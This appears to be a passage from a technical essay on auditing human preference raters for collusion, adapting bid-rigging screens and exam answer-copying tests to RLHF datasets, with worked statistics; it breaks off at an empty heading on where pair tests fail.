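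A block of items that every rater receives shows only how raters behave on those items. Suppose a ring coordinates on 1% of comparisons, such as those that mention a particular company. A random block of 50 has a 60% chance of containing none of them, so an auditor who suspects a target should include items about it. Ring members could also compare their assignments to work out which items everyone receives, then answer those honestly. The platform should therefore mix these items in with ordinary work and replace them regularly.

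Showing raters a few items twice is also useful. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest this as an inexpensive check on whether answers reflect stable preferences. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Liu and colleagues recommend checking raters against their own answers because experts may simply have different preferences.

Having raters judge some items twice gives a collusion audit an upper limit on how often independent raters should agree. If two raters answer independently and their views don't change, their expected agreement with each other cannot exceed the average of their agreement with themselves. Two raters who each repeat their own choices 80% of the time but match each other 95% of the time therefore deserve a closer look. Raters who remember their earlier answers will look more consistent than they are, which raises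 the limit and could hide collusion.

### Why the assignment rule matters

When raters are assigned at random, an auditor can calculate how much overlap to expect, so unusual overlap can by itself suggest collusion. In the 1,000-rater example, a particular team of 20 should, on average, fill all three places on fewer than one of the 100,000 comparisons. If its members filled all three on 30 comparisons, they had probably found a way to choose their work.

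When raters choose their tasks, honest raters can share many more items. Suppose 2,000 of the comparisons are in Portuguese and only 20 raters can read them. If those 20 do all the Portuguese work and nothing else, each pair shares about 32 items, more than 50 times the average for the pool. The auditor should compare these raters with one another or with people eligible for the same tasks, not with the whole pool.

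Agreement is harder to interpret when raters choose their own tasks. People who pick the same tasks may agree because they have similar knowledge or tastes, or because they all prefer easy questions on which everyone agrees. An auditor therefore needs a record of which tasks each rater was eligible for, saw and skipped. Conferences have a similar record in their reviewers' bids. Skips matter even when tasks are assigned at random, because a rater with unlimited skips can keep skipping until the item they want appears.

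### What the public datasets allow

Outside researchers mostly depend on what developers release. The table summarises seven public datasets of human judgments on AI responses. "None described" means the papers discussed here describe no timing data for that dataset.

| Dataset | Rater identifier | Raters per item | Timing data | What it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | No | 1 | None described | Patterns across the whole pool |
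| OpenAssistant | For authors of messages, not for those who ranked them | Several, merged into one ranking | Date of each message | Finding authors whose replies rank unusually high |
| PRISM | Yes | 1 | Finish time and duration of each conversation | Checks on activity and individual habits |
| MultiPref | Yes | 4 | Time spent | Agreement tests on groups, and checks on speed |
| HelpSteer2 | No | 3 to 5 | None described | Measuring how often raters split, but not who |
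| Community Alignment | Yes | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | None described | Agreement tests on the shared prompts |
| MT-Bench | Yes | Two groups on 292 items | None described | Small comparisons between groups |

MultiPref is the most useful of these for a collusion audit. It has 227 raters and 10,461 comparisons with four labels each. If the work were spread evenly and at random, an average pair would share about 2.4 comparisons, and a group of 20 would have about 465 shared judgments. That is enough to test a suspected group but not most single pairs.

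The Community Alignment dataset, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), is larger but has less overlap between raters. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries. Some people received the same opening prompts, but each person wrote their own later prompts, so only the openings can overlap. If exactly ten people judged each of the 2,582 shared prompts, an average pair of raters would share only about 0.02 prompts. The true figure is higher if some prompts had more raters, and pairs within a country probably share more.

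PRISM has good records of individuals but no shared items, because participants wrote their own prompts. Public chatbot arenas, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions, have the same limitation. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compared the three to five judgments on each pair in HelpSteer2, but that dataset has no rater identifiers, so analysts cannot follow a person from one item to the next. Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater's identity. That may work for estimating noise, but it cannot reveal a ring, because the first label on one item and the first on the next may come from different people.

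OpenAssistant gave its volunteers an obvious incentive to collude. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes a project with points and public leaderboards, where users could earn extra points if others ranked their replies highly, so friends could have traded high rankings. But the organisers merged the rankings before releasing them, and *Dataset Card for OASST1* lists quality labels only as a value and a count. A researcher could find users whose replies did suspiciously well but could not identify who had voted for them.

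HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, offers even less. According to Zhang and colleagues, it contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, almost 1,500 each, but does not separate them by rater. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* notes that Anthropic did not select these workers for agreement, though it banned a few for very poor work. The original records could therefore help researchers study how much raters agree when they have not been screened for agreement.

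*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) shows the limits of an audit without rater identifiers. The study used an AI model to compare pairs of responses from HH-RLHF's harmlessness data against 21 principles. When at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it, the human label still favoured the other response 28.9% of the time. That figure would fit every rater doing so at about the same rate, but it would equally fit a group supplying a fifth of the labels always doing so and everyone else doing so 11% of the time. Distinguishing these cases requires the original rater records.

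## What bid-rigging screens measure and how often they are right

Competition authorities use methods called screens to look for secret agreements among firms that bid for public contracts. Their advantages over someone auditing a pool of raters are that they have records of the bids and can test their screens on confirmed cartels. A screen flags suspicious patterns for investigation but does not prove collusion by itself. In published tests, screens have classified between about 60% and 97% of contracts correctly, depending mostly on how closely the new cases resembled the cartels used to build the screens.

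### How firms rig a sealed-bid tender

In a sealed-bid tender, a public body describes a job, such as resurfacing a road, and sets a deadline. Each interested firm submits a price without seeing the other bids. After the deadline, officials open all the bids together, record them and usually give the contract to the lowest bidder. A firm that competes honestly has to guess what its rivals will charge, and it loses the job if it asks too much.

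*Machine Learning with Screens for Detecting Bid-Rigging Cartels* (Huber and Imhof, 2018) describes how four Swiss road-building cartels rigged tenders. The members first chose a winner, taking into account each firm's distance from the site, spare capacity and specialism. They then agreed on the winner's price, and the other members submitted cover bids, which are deliberately higher offers that make the tender look competitive.

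Firms that submit cover bids give up a contract, so they expect something in return. A common arrangement is bid rotation, in which members take turns winning. The cartel in the canton of Ticino kept a priority list, updated weekly, that put firms with a lot of recent work at the bottom. The cartel raised prices by about 30%, according to *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020). Other cartels use no cover bids. Their members stay out of one another's tenders, or the winner compensates the others by hiring them as subcontractors.

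### The spread of the bids and the gap below them

Cover bids tend to cluster because they have to be higher than the winner's price, but officials may become suspicious if they are far too high. The variance screen measures this clustering with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the bids (roughly, their typical distance from the average) divided by the average. Dividing by the average makes small and large contracts comparable.

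Here are five invented bids for the same job, first under competition and then under rigging, in thousands of Swiss francs:

| | Bids | Coefficient of variation | Gap between the two lowest bids | Gap divided by the spread of the losing bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 940, 965, 1,010, 1,060, 1,125 | 7.3% | 2.7% | 0.4 |
| Rigging | 1,150, 1,190, 1,205, 1,220, 1,235 | 2.7% | 3.5% | 2.1 |

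The competitive bids average 1,020 with a standard deviation of 74, while the rigged bids average 1,200 with a standard deviation of 33. Real cartels have produced differences of this size. Huber and Imhof report that the coefficient of variation in Ticino averaged 3.4% while the cartel operated and 8.9% afterwards.

The gap screen measures the difference in price between the winning bid and the runner-up. Swiss officials consider quality and references as well as price, so a cover bid, which is meant to lose, might win the contract if its price is too close to the chosen winner's. Cartels therefore tend to leave a safe margin. One Swiss cartel generally kept its cover bids at least 2% to 3% above the chosen winner's bid.

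The gap alone is a poor indicator of collusion. In the 483 tenders that Huber and Imhof studied, it averaged 4.0% when firms were colluding and 4.9% when they were competing. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the losing bids, as in the last column of the table, separates the two groups better. This ratio averaged 2.7 in the rigged tenders and 0.8 in the competitive ones. Rigging raises the ratio because it pushes the losing bids away from the winning bid and towards one another.

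An investigator can also pool the gaps between winning and losing bids from many tenders. Honest rivals sometimes lose by a tiny fraction of the price, but if cartel members always keep their bids well apart, the pooled data will contain no such narrow losses. Wallimann and colleagues cite research that uses this absence as a sign of collusion.

Both patterns can have innocent causes. Firms that buy asphalt from the same plant and use the same machines have similar costs, so their bids will be close together. A cartel that knows about the variance screen can spread out its cover bids to evade it.

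### Reruns and near ties

Some tests use situations where chance should decide who wins. In *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2022) studied Japanese tenders that officials reran because every bid had exceeded a secret price ceiling. The same firms then submitted lower bids.

Suppose the three lowest bids in the first round were 1,150, 1,153 and 1,156. Both gaps were only 3, so under competition the first and second firms should swap places in the rerun about as often as the second and third. In a cartel, the chosen winner has to stay in front, but the order of the losers does not matter. An investigator might find that in 200 such reruns the lowest bidder stayed ahead of the second 190 times, but the second stayed ahead of the third only 105 times. A cost advantage would not easily explain the difference, because the gaps were equally small.

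Near ties allow a similar test without a rerun. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022), a background note for competition authorities, explains that firms that barely won should resemble firms that barely lost. If the narrow winners already held the contract much more often than the narrow losers, the bidders may have agreed to let incumbents keep their work.

For example, if luck decided 400 near ties between an incumbent and a challenger, the incumbents should win about 200, give or take 10. If they won 260, luck would be a very unlikely explanation. The result still wouldn't prove a cartel, because a corrupt official could have told the incumbents what price to beat.

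Tests of this kind need data from many tenders and usually assess a whole market. Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, consider them useful as an early warning but rarely enough to open a formal investigation, because authorities need to suspect particular firms before they can search their offices.

### Accuracy on cartels that the model already knows

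Huber and Imhof combined several screens with machine learning. Their data contained 300 tenders from the periods when the four cartels were active and 183 from afterwards, when the firms were competing. They trained models on a random three quarters of the tenders, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with new random splits. One type of model classified 82% of the test tenders correctly and another 83%. Labeling every tender as rigged would have been correct 62% of the time. The two most useful measurements were a version of the relative gap and the coefficient of variation.

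The first model caught 91% of the rigged tenders but also wrongly flagged 31% of the competitive ones. Raising the predicted probability required to flag a tender from 50% to 70% reduced these rates to 77% and 15%.

Even with the stricter rule, most flags could be wrong in a market where rigging is less common than in this sample. If 100 of 1,000 tenders were rigged, the model would flag 77 of those and 135 of the 900 honest ones, so only 36% of the flagged tenders would be rigged. According to the OECD, South Korea's competition authority had a similar problem with the automated tool it launched in 2006, which gave high scores to so many contracts that officials had trouble choosing which ones to investigate. They used it in 16 cases that ended in sanctions between 2007 and 2021, and 13 of those came in 2018 or later, after a series of improvements.

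The Swiss test was also easier than a real search would be. The training and test tenders came from the same four cartels, so the training data already included bids from every cartel in the test. All the bidders in the rigged tenders belonged to the cartel, and they kept to their agreements.

### When only some bidders collude

Bids from firms outside the cartel can make a rigged tender look competitive. If two honest firms join the rigged tender in the table and bid 1,060 and 1,340, the coefficient of variation rises from 2.7% to 7.1%. That is almost the same as in the competitive example, although five of the seven firms are still colluding.

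Wallimann and colleagues deal with this by calculating the screens for every subgroup of three or four bids. Seven bids contain 35 subgroups of four. In the example, the subgroup of the four cover bids has a coefficient of variation of only 1.6%. The model receives the average, median, lowest and highest value of each screen across the subgroups, and learns which of them matter.

In one set of tenders with both cartel members and outsiders, the lowest coefficient of variation among subgroups of four bids averaged 3.2%, compared with 6.2% in competitive tenders. A low value suggests collusion but doesn't prove it, because some honest bids will be close together by luck.

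The researchers first tested the method by adding simulated honest bids to the Ticino tenders. They compared it with a rule from an earlier investigation, which flags a tender if the coefficient of variation is below 6% and the gap is larger than the standard deviation of the losing bids. This rule caught 85% of the rigged tenders with no outsiders but only 15% with five. With five outsiders, a machine-learning model that used screens for the whole tender classified 76% of all tenders correctly, compared with 86% for a model that also used screens for the subgroups.

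The gain was smaller in data from two real Swiss cartels that sometimes faced outsiders. Where cartel members made up an average of 88% of the bidders, the subgroups raised accuracy from 77% to 82%. Where members made up 71%, accuracy rose from 61% to 65%, not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss. Wallimann and colleagues suggest that the real cartels reacted to outsiders. Members of one cartel are known to have decided together which contracts to rig or compete for, and they had less reason to collude when many outsiders were bidding. The simulated outsiders had no such effect because the cartel's bids were already set.

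A ring of raters will usually share its items with honest raters, so a test that combines all the labels on an item would have the same weakness as a screen for the whole tender.

### Accuracy on new cartels

An authority mostly wants to find cartels it doesn't know about. In *Public procurement cartels*, Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues (2026) tested how well screens find them, using 73 proven cartels from seven European countries. Their data rarely included the losing bids, so they could not calculate the variance and gap screens. They instead used signs such as the number of bids, the use of subcontractors, the number of different buyers a firm sold to, and whether the first digits of contract prices followed their usual distribution.

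When the researchers trained and tested a model on a single cartel, it classified 93% to 97% of contracts correctly. They then trained models on many cartels and tested them in three ways. The table shows the results for their random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

| Contracts used for the test | Correct | Ranking score | Competitive contracts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
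| Other contracts from the same cartels | 84% | 0.90 | 12% |
| Cartels left out of the training data | 72% | 0.66 | 43% |
| A country left out of the training data | 69% | 0.58 | 20% |

The ranking score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen cartel contract as riskier than a randomly chosen competitive one. Guessing would score 0.5, so 0.58 is very weak, even though the model classified 69% of the contracts correctly. Accuracy can look high because most contracts in some countries were competitive. In France, 90% of the labelled contracts dated from after the cartels, so a model that never flagged anything would have been right 90% of the time.

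Fazekas and colleagues also applied their best model to 3.3 million contracts and concluded that firms engaged in potentially collusive behaviour had won about a third of them. This estimate deserves caution because the average predicted risk was 44%, close to the 42% share of cartel contracts in the training data. A model that could barely distinguish collusive from competitive contracts in unfamiliar markets would give a similar average.

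Graph neural networks have done better on new markets. Imhof and colleagues built one that links tenders with many of the same bidders. If firms A, B, C and D bid in one tender and A, B, C and E in another, the tenders share three of five firms, so the link's strength starts at 0.6 and falls as the time between the tenders grows. The model then combines each tender's screens with those of the tenders linked to it, so one odd result matters less if the same firms have submitted suspicious bids several times.

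The researchers tested this model on each of eight markets in Switzerland and Okinawa, Japan, after training it on the other seven. It classified 91% of tenders correctly on average, compared with 76% for an older method that treated each tender separately. The 91% is somewhat inflated because the researchers tried many settings, with averages from 79% to 91%, and used these same test results to pick the best one. When they added three markets, from Brazil, Finland and Sweden, average accuracy across all the markets was 84%, but only 69% to 73% in the new ones.

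They also applied a model trained on 11 markets to two American ones. In California's road-building market, where nobody has proved a cartel, it flagged only 6% of tenders. In a market for school milk in Ohio, it found 44 of the 200 rigged tenders and classified 62% of all tenders correctly, compared with 78% if it had never flagged any.

One reason screens are less accurate on new cartels is that normal bidding differs from market to market. In the data that Imhof and colleagues used, the coefficient of variation averaged 7.4% in the rigged tenders of one Swiss market and 7.2% in the competitive tenders of another, so no single cut-off could separate rigged from competitive tenders in both.

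Cartels also rig tenders in different ways, which can push the same measurement in opposite directions. Fazekas and colleagues' model rated firms as high-risk when their tenders attracted either very few bids or very many. Having very few bids is consistent with cartel members staying away, and having very many is consistent with them submitting a lot of cover bids. A model trained only on one kind of cartel could mistake the other for healthy competition. In Ohio, some firms may have stayed away, and more than three quarters of the tenders had only three bids, so there was hardly any spread to measure.

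Training labels contain errors. Fazekas and colleagues counted every contract that a convicted firm won during the cartel period as collusive, although the firm may have won some of them honestly. In one of the Okinawan markets, collusion probably continued into the period the researchers labelled competitive. A model tested on the cartels it was trained on can also score well by learning which sectors and firm sizes those cases involved, which helps much less in a new market.

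### How the Swiss authority used a screen to open a case

The Swiss Competition Commission (COMCO), where Imhof works, opened an investigation in 2013 largely because of a statistical analysis. According to the OECD, it was the first time such an analysis had led to a case. COMCO had examined tenders from 2004 to 2010 in the canton of St. Gallen. The coefficient of variation and the relative gap were inconclusive for the canton as a whole, so COMCO looked for a cartel involving only some firms and contracts.

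It did this in four steps. It first picked out the tenders with a low coefficient of variation and a high relative gap, then checked whether the same group of firms kept bidding in them. Next, it looked at where the contracts were and whether other firms in the area could have disrupted an agreement. Finally, it compared the bids of pairs of suspected firms for signs of rotation, such as one firm bidding low to win while the other bid high. These steps pointed to road builders in the See-Gaster region.

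The grouping made up for a weak screen. Wallimann and colleagues later applied the simple rule based on the coefficient of variation and the relative gap to data from See-Gaster and another Swiss cartel. Among tenders without outsiders, it flagged only 33% of the rigged ones and 10% of the competitive ones, so a flag on a single tender is poor evidence of rigging. But suppose a group of firms bid together in 60 tenders. The rule should flag about 6 if they were competing and about 20 if they were rigging bids. If the tenders are independent of one another, a competing group would rarely get 20 flags by chance.

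The statistics were enough only to start the investigation, which began with six firms. Six months later, COMCO added two more firms that the analysis had missed. One had not bid for any of the canton's contracts, and the other was small and had taken part in too few suspicious tenders.

COMCO's 2016 decision contains details that nobody could have found in the bids. The cartel's members met once or twice a month. Before each meeting, one of them sent round a table of upcoming contracts with a column for each firm, and the firms put one star beside the jobs they wanted and two beside those they wanted very much. They usually discussed prices at separate meetings. Two firms applied for leniency, which offers lower penalties in return for cooperation, and two others settled. COMCO showed that the cartel had discussed more than 400 contracts and tried to rig at least 200 of them, worth 67.5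 million francs. It fined the eight firms about 5 million francs in total, and four of them appealed.

The cartel had already stopped in June 2009, after COMCO searched firms in another canton, so the case was possible only because the cartel's own canton had kept its old bid records.

The OECD explains that a screen alone is rarely enough to prove a breach of competition law, because suspicious bids could come from either an agreement or independent decisions. Opening an investigation requires less evidence than a final decision. In a Brazilian case about fire protection services, officials first noticed that two bidders had given the same contact email address. The competition authority then ran several screens, and a judge issued search warrants based on the results. The searches produced evidence that firms had exchanged sensitive information.

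### What carries over to ratings

To apply these screens to a preference dataset, an auditor could treat each comparison of two AI responses as a tender, each rater's label as a bid and the response with the most votes as the winner. This loses much of the evidence, because a label contains far less information than a price. Two firms are unlikely to both ask for exactly 1,205,350 francs by coincidence, but two raters choosing between the same two responses will often agree without colluding. If 80% of honest raters prefer one response, five of them will all agree about a third of the time. Scores from 1 to 10, which many conferences use for papers, contain more information than a label but less than a price.

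Raters in a ring also don't need cover bids, because they can all vote for the same response. In a cartel, all the members but one have to lose, and their losing bids reveal the collusion. Reviewer rings are closer to bid rotation, since the members can take turns as the author whose paper gets the favourable reviews.

The near-tie test is misleading when each comparison has only a few votes. Suppose 60% of honest raters prefer one model's responses. With five raters, that model wins 3 to 2 in 35% of comparisons and loses 2 to 3 in 23%, so it wins 60% of the near ties without any collusion. With 100 raters or more, near ties would mostly come from comparisons where raters really are divided, so the test would be more reliable.

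Machine-learning screens would need examples of known rings, and there are no published cases of confirmed label rings. Developers could instead plant simulated rings in real data and train a model on those. The model would then recognise the kinds of ring that its developers had thought of, but the results on new cartels suggest that it could do much worse on others.

Bajari and Ye's test checks whether two firms' bids are still correlated after accounting for their costs. It adapts more easily because it compares the same pair of firms across many tenders. The table below lists the other screens.

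| Screen | What plays the part of the bid | What plays the part of the tender | What plays the part of the winner | Where the translation breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | A rater's label or score | A comparison with several raters | The response with the most votes | Honest raters often agree unanimously on easy items |
| Gap between the lowest bids | A rater's vote | A comparison with several raters | The response with the most votes | Votes have no price, and no ring member has to lose |
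| Order in reruns | A rater's first and second labels | A comparison that the same raters judge twice | The response that wins the first vote | Raters may remember their answers, and a clear favourite wins twice honestly |
| Near ties | A rater's vote | A comparison decided by one vote | The response that narrowly wins | Popular responses win most near ties unless there are many raters |
| Subgroups of bids | The labels of three or four raters | A set of comparisons that they all judged | The response that the subgroup supports | Any three raters who choose between two responses include two who agree, so the test needs many shared items |
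| Links between tenders | A rater's presence on a comparison | A comparison | None needed | If the platform assigns items at random, shared items reveal little |
| Bid rotation | A rater's vote | A series of comparisons | The person or company that benefits | Preference datasets seldom show who benefits |

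## Testing whether pairs of raters agree too often

To test two raters for excess agreement, an auditor predicts how often their ratings would match without any contact, then checks whether they match more often than chance would likely explain. Economists have done this for firms that bid against each other, and exam researchers have done it for students suspected of copying.

### Two tests from road contracts

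Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, derived two conditions that the bids of competing firms should meet. Like the labels of honest raters, the bids should be conditionally independent, given everything the firms publicly know about one another's costs. If z stands for this public information, the joint distribution of the bids is the product of the separate ones:

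G(b1, ..., bN; z) = G1(b1; z) × ... × GN(bN; z).

Exchangeability means that costs alone determine how firms bid, whoever their rivals are. If two firms swapped costs, they would also swap bidding patterns, so G1(b; x, y) = G2(b; y, x), where the first entry after the semicolon is firm 1's costs and the second is firm 2's. A cartel can break this condition because its members compete less hard against one another than against outsiders.

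Bajari and Ye tested both conditions on contracts for resealing roads in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998. They predicted each bid from the firm's distance to the job, how busy it was, where its rivals were and similar facts. The part of a bid that the prediction leaves unexplained is its residual. For each pair of firms, they calculated the correlation r between the residuals in the n auctions that both had entered, and converted it to a z-score:

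z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 - r)) × √(n - 3).

A z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction occurs by chance 5% of the time. Four of 23 pairs with at least four shared auctions failed this test. The clearest case was the largest firm in the market and a rival, with r = -0.52 over 67 auctions and z = -4.66. A negative correlation is consistent with cover bids, because one firm bids high when the other bids low. The largest firm and a different rival failed the exchangeability test (p = 0.004), and the owners of both firms had earlier faced penalties for bid rigging.

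Bajari and Ye still did not conclude that anyone was colluding. They asked two industry experts what profit margins were realistic, and the margins implied by competition fitted the experts' answers far better than those implied by collusion.

An earlier version of the analysis produced many more failures. When Bajari and Ye described the pattern to contractors, the contractors pointed out that firms do better in states whose regulations they know, so the researchers added a measure of local experience. An auditor who finds unexplained agreement between raters could likewise ask people who know the work what the model leaves out. Passing the tests doesn't rule out collusion either, because if all the firms in a market agreed to bid 10% above their competitive price, they would meet both conditions.

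### From bids to labels

An auditor needs a predicted probability for each label to run the independence test. When items have a correct answer, the usual model is Dawid and Skene's (1979), which gives each rater a table of error rates like the nine-entry tables that Huang and colleagues used. *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* (Song, Liu and Zhang, 2021) describes simpler versions in which all raters are equally accurate, or each rater is equally accurate on every kind of item.

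Preference comparisons usually have no correct answer, so a Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for each rater suits them better. For example:

log-odds that rater i picks the first response on item t = s_t + a_i + c_i × L_t.

Here s_t is the difference in score between the two responses, a_i is the rater's tendency to pick whichever response comes first, L_t is how much longer the first response is, and c_i is the rater's preference for length. If p is the model's probability that the rater picks the first response, the residual is (label - p) / √(p(1 - p)), where the label is 1 if the rater picked it and 0 otherwise. The auditor multiplies the two raters' residuals on each shared item, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the number of shared items. For independent raters, the result behaves roughly like a z-score. Ring members should have positively correlated residuals,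 because their collusion doesn't require any of them to lose.

Counting matches is simpler. If two raters pick the first response on an item with probabilities p and q, they match with probability pq + (1 - p)(1 - q). *Comparing Clustering Methods in Group-level Test Collusion Detection* gives the same formula for exam questions marked right or wrong. Two raters with probabilities of 80% and 70% should match 62% of the time. Adding the match probabilities for all shared items gives the expected number of matches.

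A similar test of exchangeability assumes that raters who can't see who else has an item will judge it the same way whoever the others are. Suppose a rater picks one company's model in 100 of 200 comparisons shared with strangers, but in 30 of 40 shared with a particular colleague. If the platform assigned the items at random, the difference between 50% and 75% has a z-score of 2.9. This test only catches raters who change their behaviour when a partner has the same item, so it would miss two people who always vote for that company.

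### Why shared mistakes count for more

Two good students will both get most answers right without copying, so many methods for detecting copying in exams focus on wrong answers. *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying* (Lewis and Thayer, 1998) reports that the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, uses the K-index, which measures unusual agreement between two people's incorrect answers. *Using Selected Indices to Monitor Cheating on Multiple-Choice Exams* describes a simpler index, which divides the number of identical wrong answers by the number of questions the two students answered differently. A pair with 12 identical wrong answers and 6 different answers would score 2.

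In a preference dataset, shared unpopular choices can be evidence of copying, as shared wrong answers are in an exam. Suppose 90% of honest raters prefer response A and 10% prefer B. Two independent raters will both pick B 1% of the time, but if one copies the other, both will pick B 10% of the time. Seeing both pick B therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 10, while seeing both pick A multiplies them by only 1.11 (90% divided by 81%). One shared unpopular choice is about as strong evidence as 22 shared popular ones. However, two raters may also share an unpopular choice because they have similar tastes, which is less of a problem in an exam with an answer key.

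Methods that compare only errors ignore some of the evidence. If a student copies a perfect paper, the two papers have no errors in common. *Bellezza & Bellezza (1989)*, a guide to one of these methods from the software company Assessment Systems, quotes a review that criticized the method for not using matching correct answers.

Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, studied tests that use only the total number of matching answers, right and wrong. They proved that flagging pairs with a high total catches at least as much copying as any other such test with the same rate of false alarms, provided that the investigator knows the probability of a match on each question. A test that gives rare matches more weight might do better.

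Those probabilities are never known exactly, so Romero and colleagues compared ways of estimating them, using data from 12 national school exams in Colombia. The ω index did best. It estimates how likely a student of a given ability is to pick each option, then calculates

ω = (M - Σπ) / √(Σπ(1 - π)),

where M is the number of matches and π is the probability of a match on each question. The best version treated one student's answers as fixed and asked how likely the other was to reproduce them. That suits a rater who copies from an unwitting colleague. When two people work together, Romero and colleagues consider a version that treats them alike more appropriate.

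Exam rooms with stricter supervision had fewer suspicious pairs, as expected if the index detects copying, but supervision was not randomly assigned. After the pandemic moved many exams online without supervision, *Detecting suspicious persons in multiple-choice tests* (Uçar and Doğan, 2026) compared ω with the generalized binomial test, which uses the matching formula above.

### One suspicious pair among 499,500

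Suppose two raters share 100 comparisons. Honest raters with the same rating habits would match on 65 on average, but these two match on 80. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.65 × 0.35) = 4.8, so z = (80 - 65) / 4.8 = 3.1. Two independent raters would match at least this often about once in 1,300 tries.

Song and colleagues convert the excess into a rate of collusion. They assume that two raters collude on a share H of items, always giving those items the same label, and work independently on the rest. If independent raters match with probability m, the pair's overall rate of agreement is H + (1 - H)m. With m = 65%, a pair that agrees on 80% of its comparisons would be colluding on about 43% of them.

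If the auditor already suspected these two, that would be a good reason to look further. A search of the whole pool is different. If 1,000 raters all judge the same 100 comparisons, they form 499,500 pairs, and a threshold of p = 0.001 will flag about 500 honest ones. (The figure is closer to 390 in practice, because the cut-off has to be a whole number of matches.)

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of any false flag by the number of tests. A 5% risk divided among 499,500 pairs is about 1 in 10 million for each. To be flagged, a pair must then match on 89 of its 100 shared comparisons by an exact calculation, or 90 by the normal approximation. A pair that truly agrees 80% of the time would reach 89 matches only about 1% of the time. It would have a roughly even chance of being flagged if it shared about 275 comparisons at that rate, or if it copied on 69% of its 100.

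The correction would also have changed Bajari and Ye's list of suspects. With 23 pairs and a 5% threshold, about one honest pair should fail the independence test by chance. Under Bonferroni, two of the four pairs that failed would still fail, including the pair made up of the largest firm and the rival it met in 67 auctions.

Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged pairs that are honest. Benjamini and Hochberg proposed the standard procedure in 1995. The auditor lists the p-values of all m pairs from smallest to largest and chooses a tolerable share q, such as 10%. The auditor then finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no more than (k/m) × q, and flags the first k pairs. The threshold loosens as more pairs have small p-values.

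To compare the three rules, suppose the pool contains a ring of 20 raters whose 190 pairs agree 85% of the time, while all other pairs agree 65% of the time.

| Rule | Matches needed out of 100 | Ring pairs flagged, out of 190 | Honest pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.001 for each pair | 80 | 177 | 391 |
| Bonferroni, 5% risk of any false flag | 89 | 31 | Almost none |
| False discovery rate of 10% | 84 | 128 | 10 |

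The false discovery rate is an average, and its original guarantee assumes independent tests. Tests of pairs that share a rater are related, so an auditor should try the procedure on simulated pools first. Romero and colleagues recommend the same procedure for finding exam rooms with widespread copying. In Colombia, everyone in a room with many flags retakes the exam under closer supervision.

No correction helps if the expected agreement is wrong. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 raters are unusually careful and honestly match one another 75% of the time. They form 19,900 pairs, and about three of those would reach 90 matches by chance. If the model's expected agreement were 65% for everyone, those pairs would be flagged as near-certain colluders.

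### What happened with real crowdworkers

Researchers rarely know which workers colluded. An exception is the dataset that KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2014) released with *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*. It contains 123 people's ratings of 20 products on a scale from 1 to 10. Afterwards, 36 of them admitted to colluding in about six groups of 2 to 11 people, apparently to get paid without doing the work. According to the researchers, one member of a group rated the products and the others copied the ratings with small changes to avoid detection.

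The researchers subtracted each product's average rating from its individual ratings to get a list of each person's deviations from the average. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, which equals 1 when two people deviate in exactly the same pattern. Flagging pairs above 0.85 found 94.7% of the colluders, and 85.7% of the people flagged were colluders. Some of the other people flagged may have colluded without admitting it. The researchers chose the cut-off by experiment, so it might work less well on new data.

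The copying distorted the results even though the colluders didn't seem to care which products did well. It moved the average rating by 5.3% or more for at least half of the products, and by as much as 17.9%. Counting each detected group as a single rater reduced the median error to 0.7% and the largest to 2.9%.

An auditor of preference labels should expect weaker results. A choice between two responses reveals less than a score from 1 to 10, and colluders are probably rarer among preference raters than in this dataset, where they made up nearly a third of the people. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues also warn that their method suits opinions better than questions with correct answers, because it might flag two people who agree only because both are right.

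Song and colleagues built a method that estimates H for every pair, together with the raters' error rates and the correct labels. It includes a penalty that sets H to zero unless the evidence for collusion is strong enough. They tried it on a dataset in which 39 people decided which of two species of blue bird each of 108 photos showed. Every pair had all 108 photos in common, so a lack of overlap was not a problem. The number of flagged pairs depended almost entirely on the model used for honest raters.

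| Assumption about honest raters | Pairs flagged, out of 741 | Photos labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All equally accurate | 446 | 76% |
| Each has a single accuracy | 305 | 58% |
| Each has separate error rates for the two species | 0 | 88% |

The last model fits best, and it finds no collusion. A likely explanation is that many people made the same mistake, taking one species for the other, and the simpler models counted these shared errors as copying.

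A richer model doesn't always reduce the number of flags. In another dataset, where people decided whether photos showed ducks, the model with separate error rates flagged 301 of 1,310 pairs. When the researchers gave it the true share of duck photos, it labelled 91% of the photos correctly instead of 60%, but flagged 878 pairs. Nobody knows whether any of these people colluded. An auditor could run several reasonable models and give priority to pairs that all of them flag.

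The researchers also ran their method on the ratings with admitted colluders, after converting the scores into four categories. With the two most flexible models, the method clearly detected the colluding groups but also made some false detections.

### Where pair tests fail

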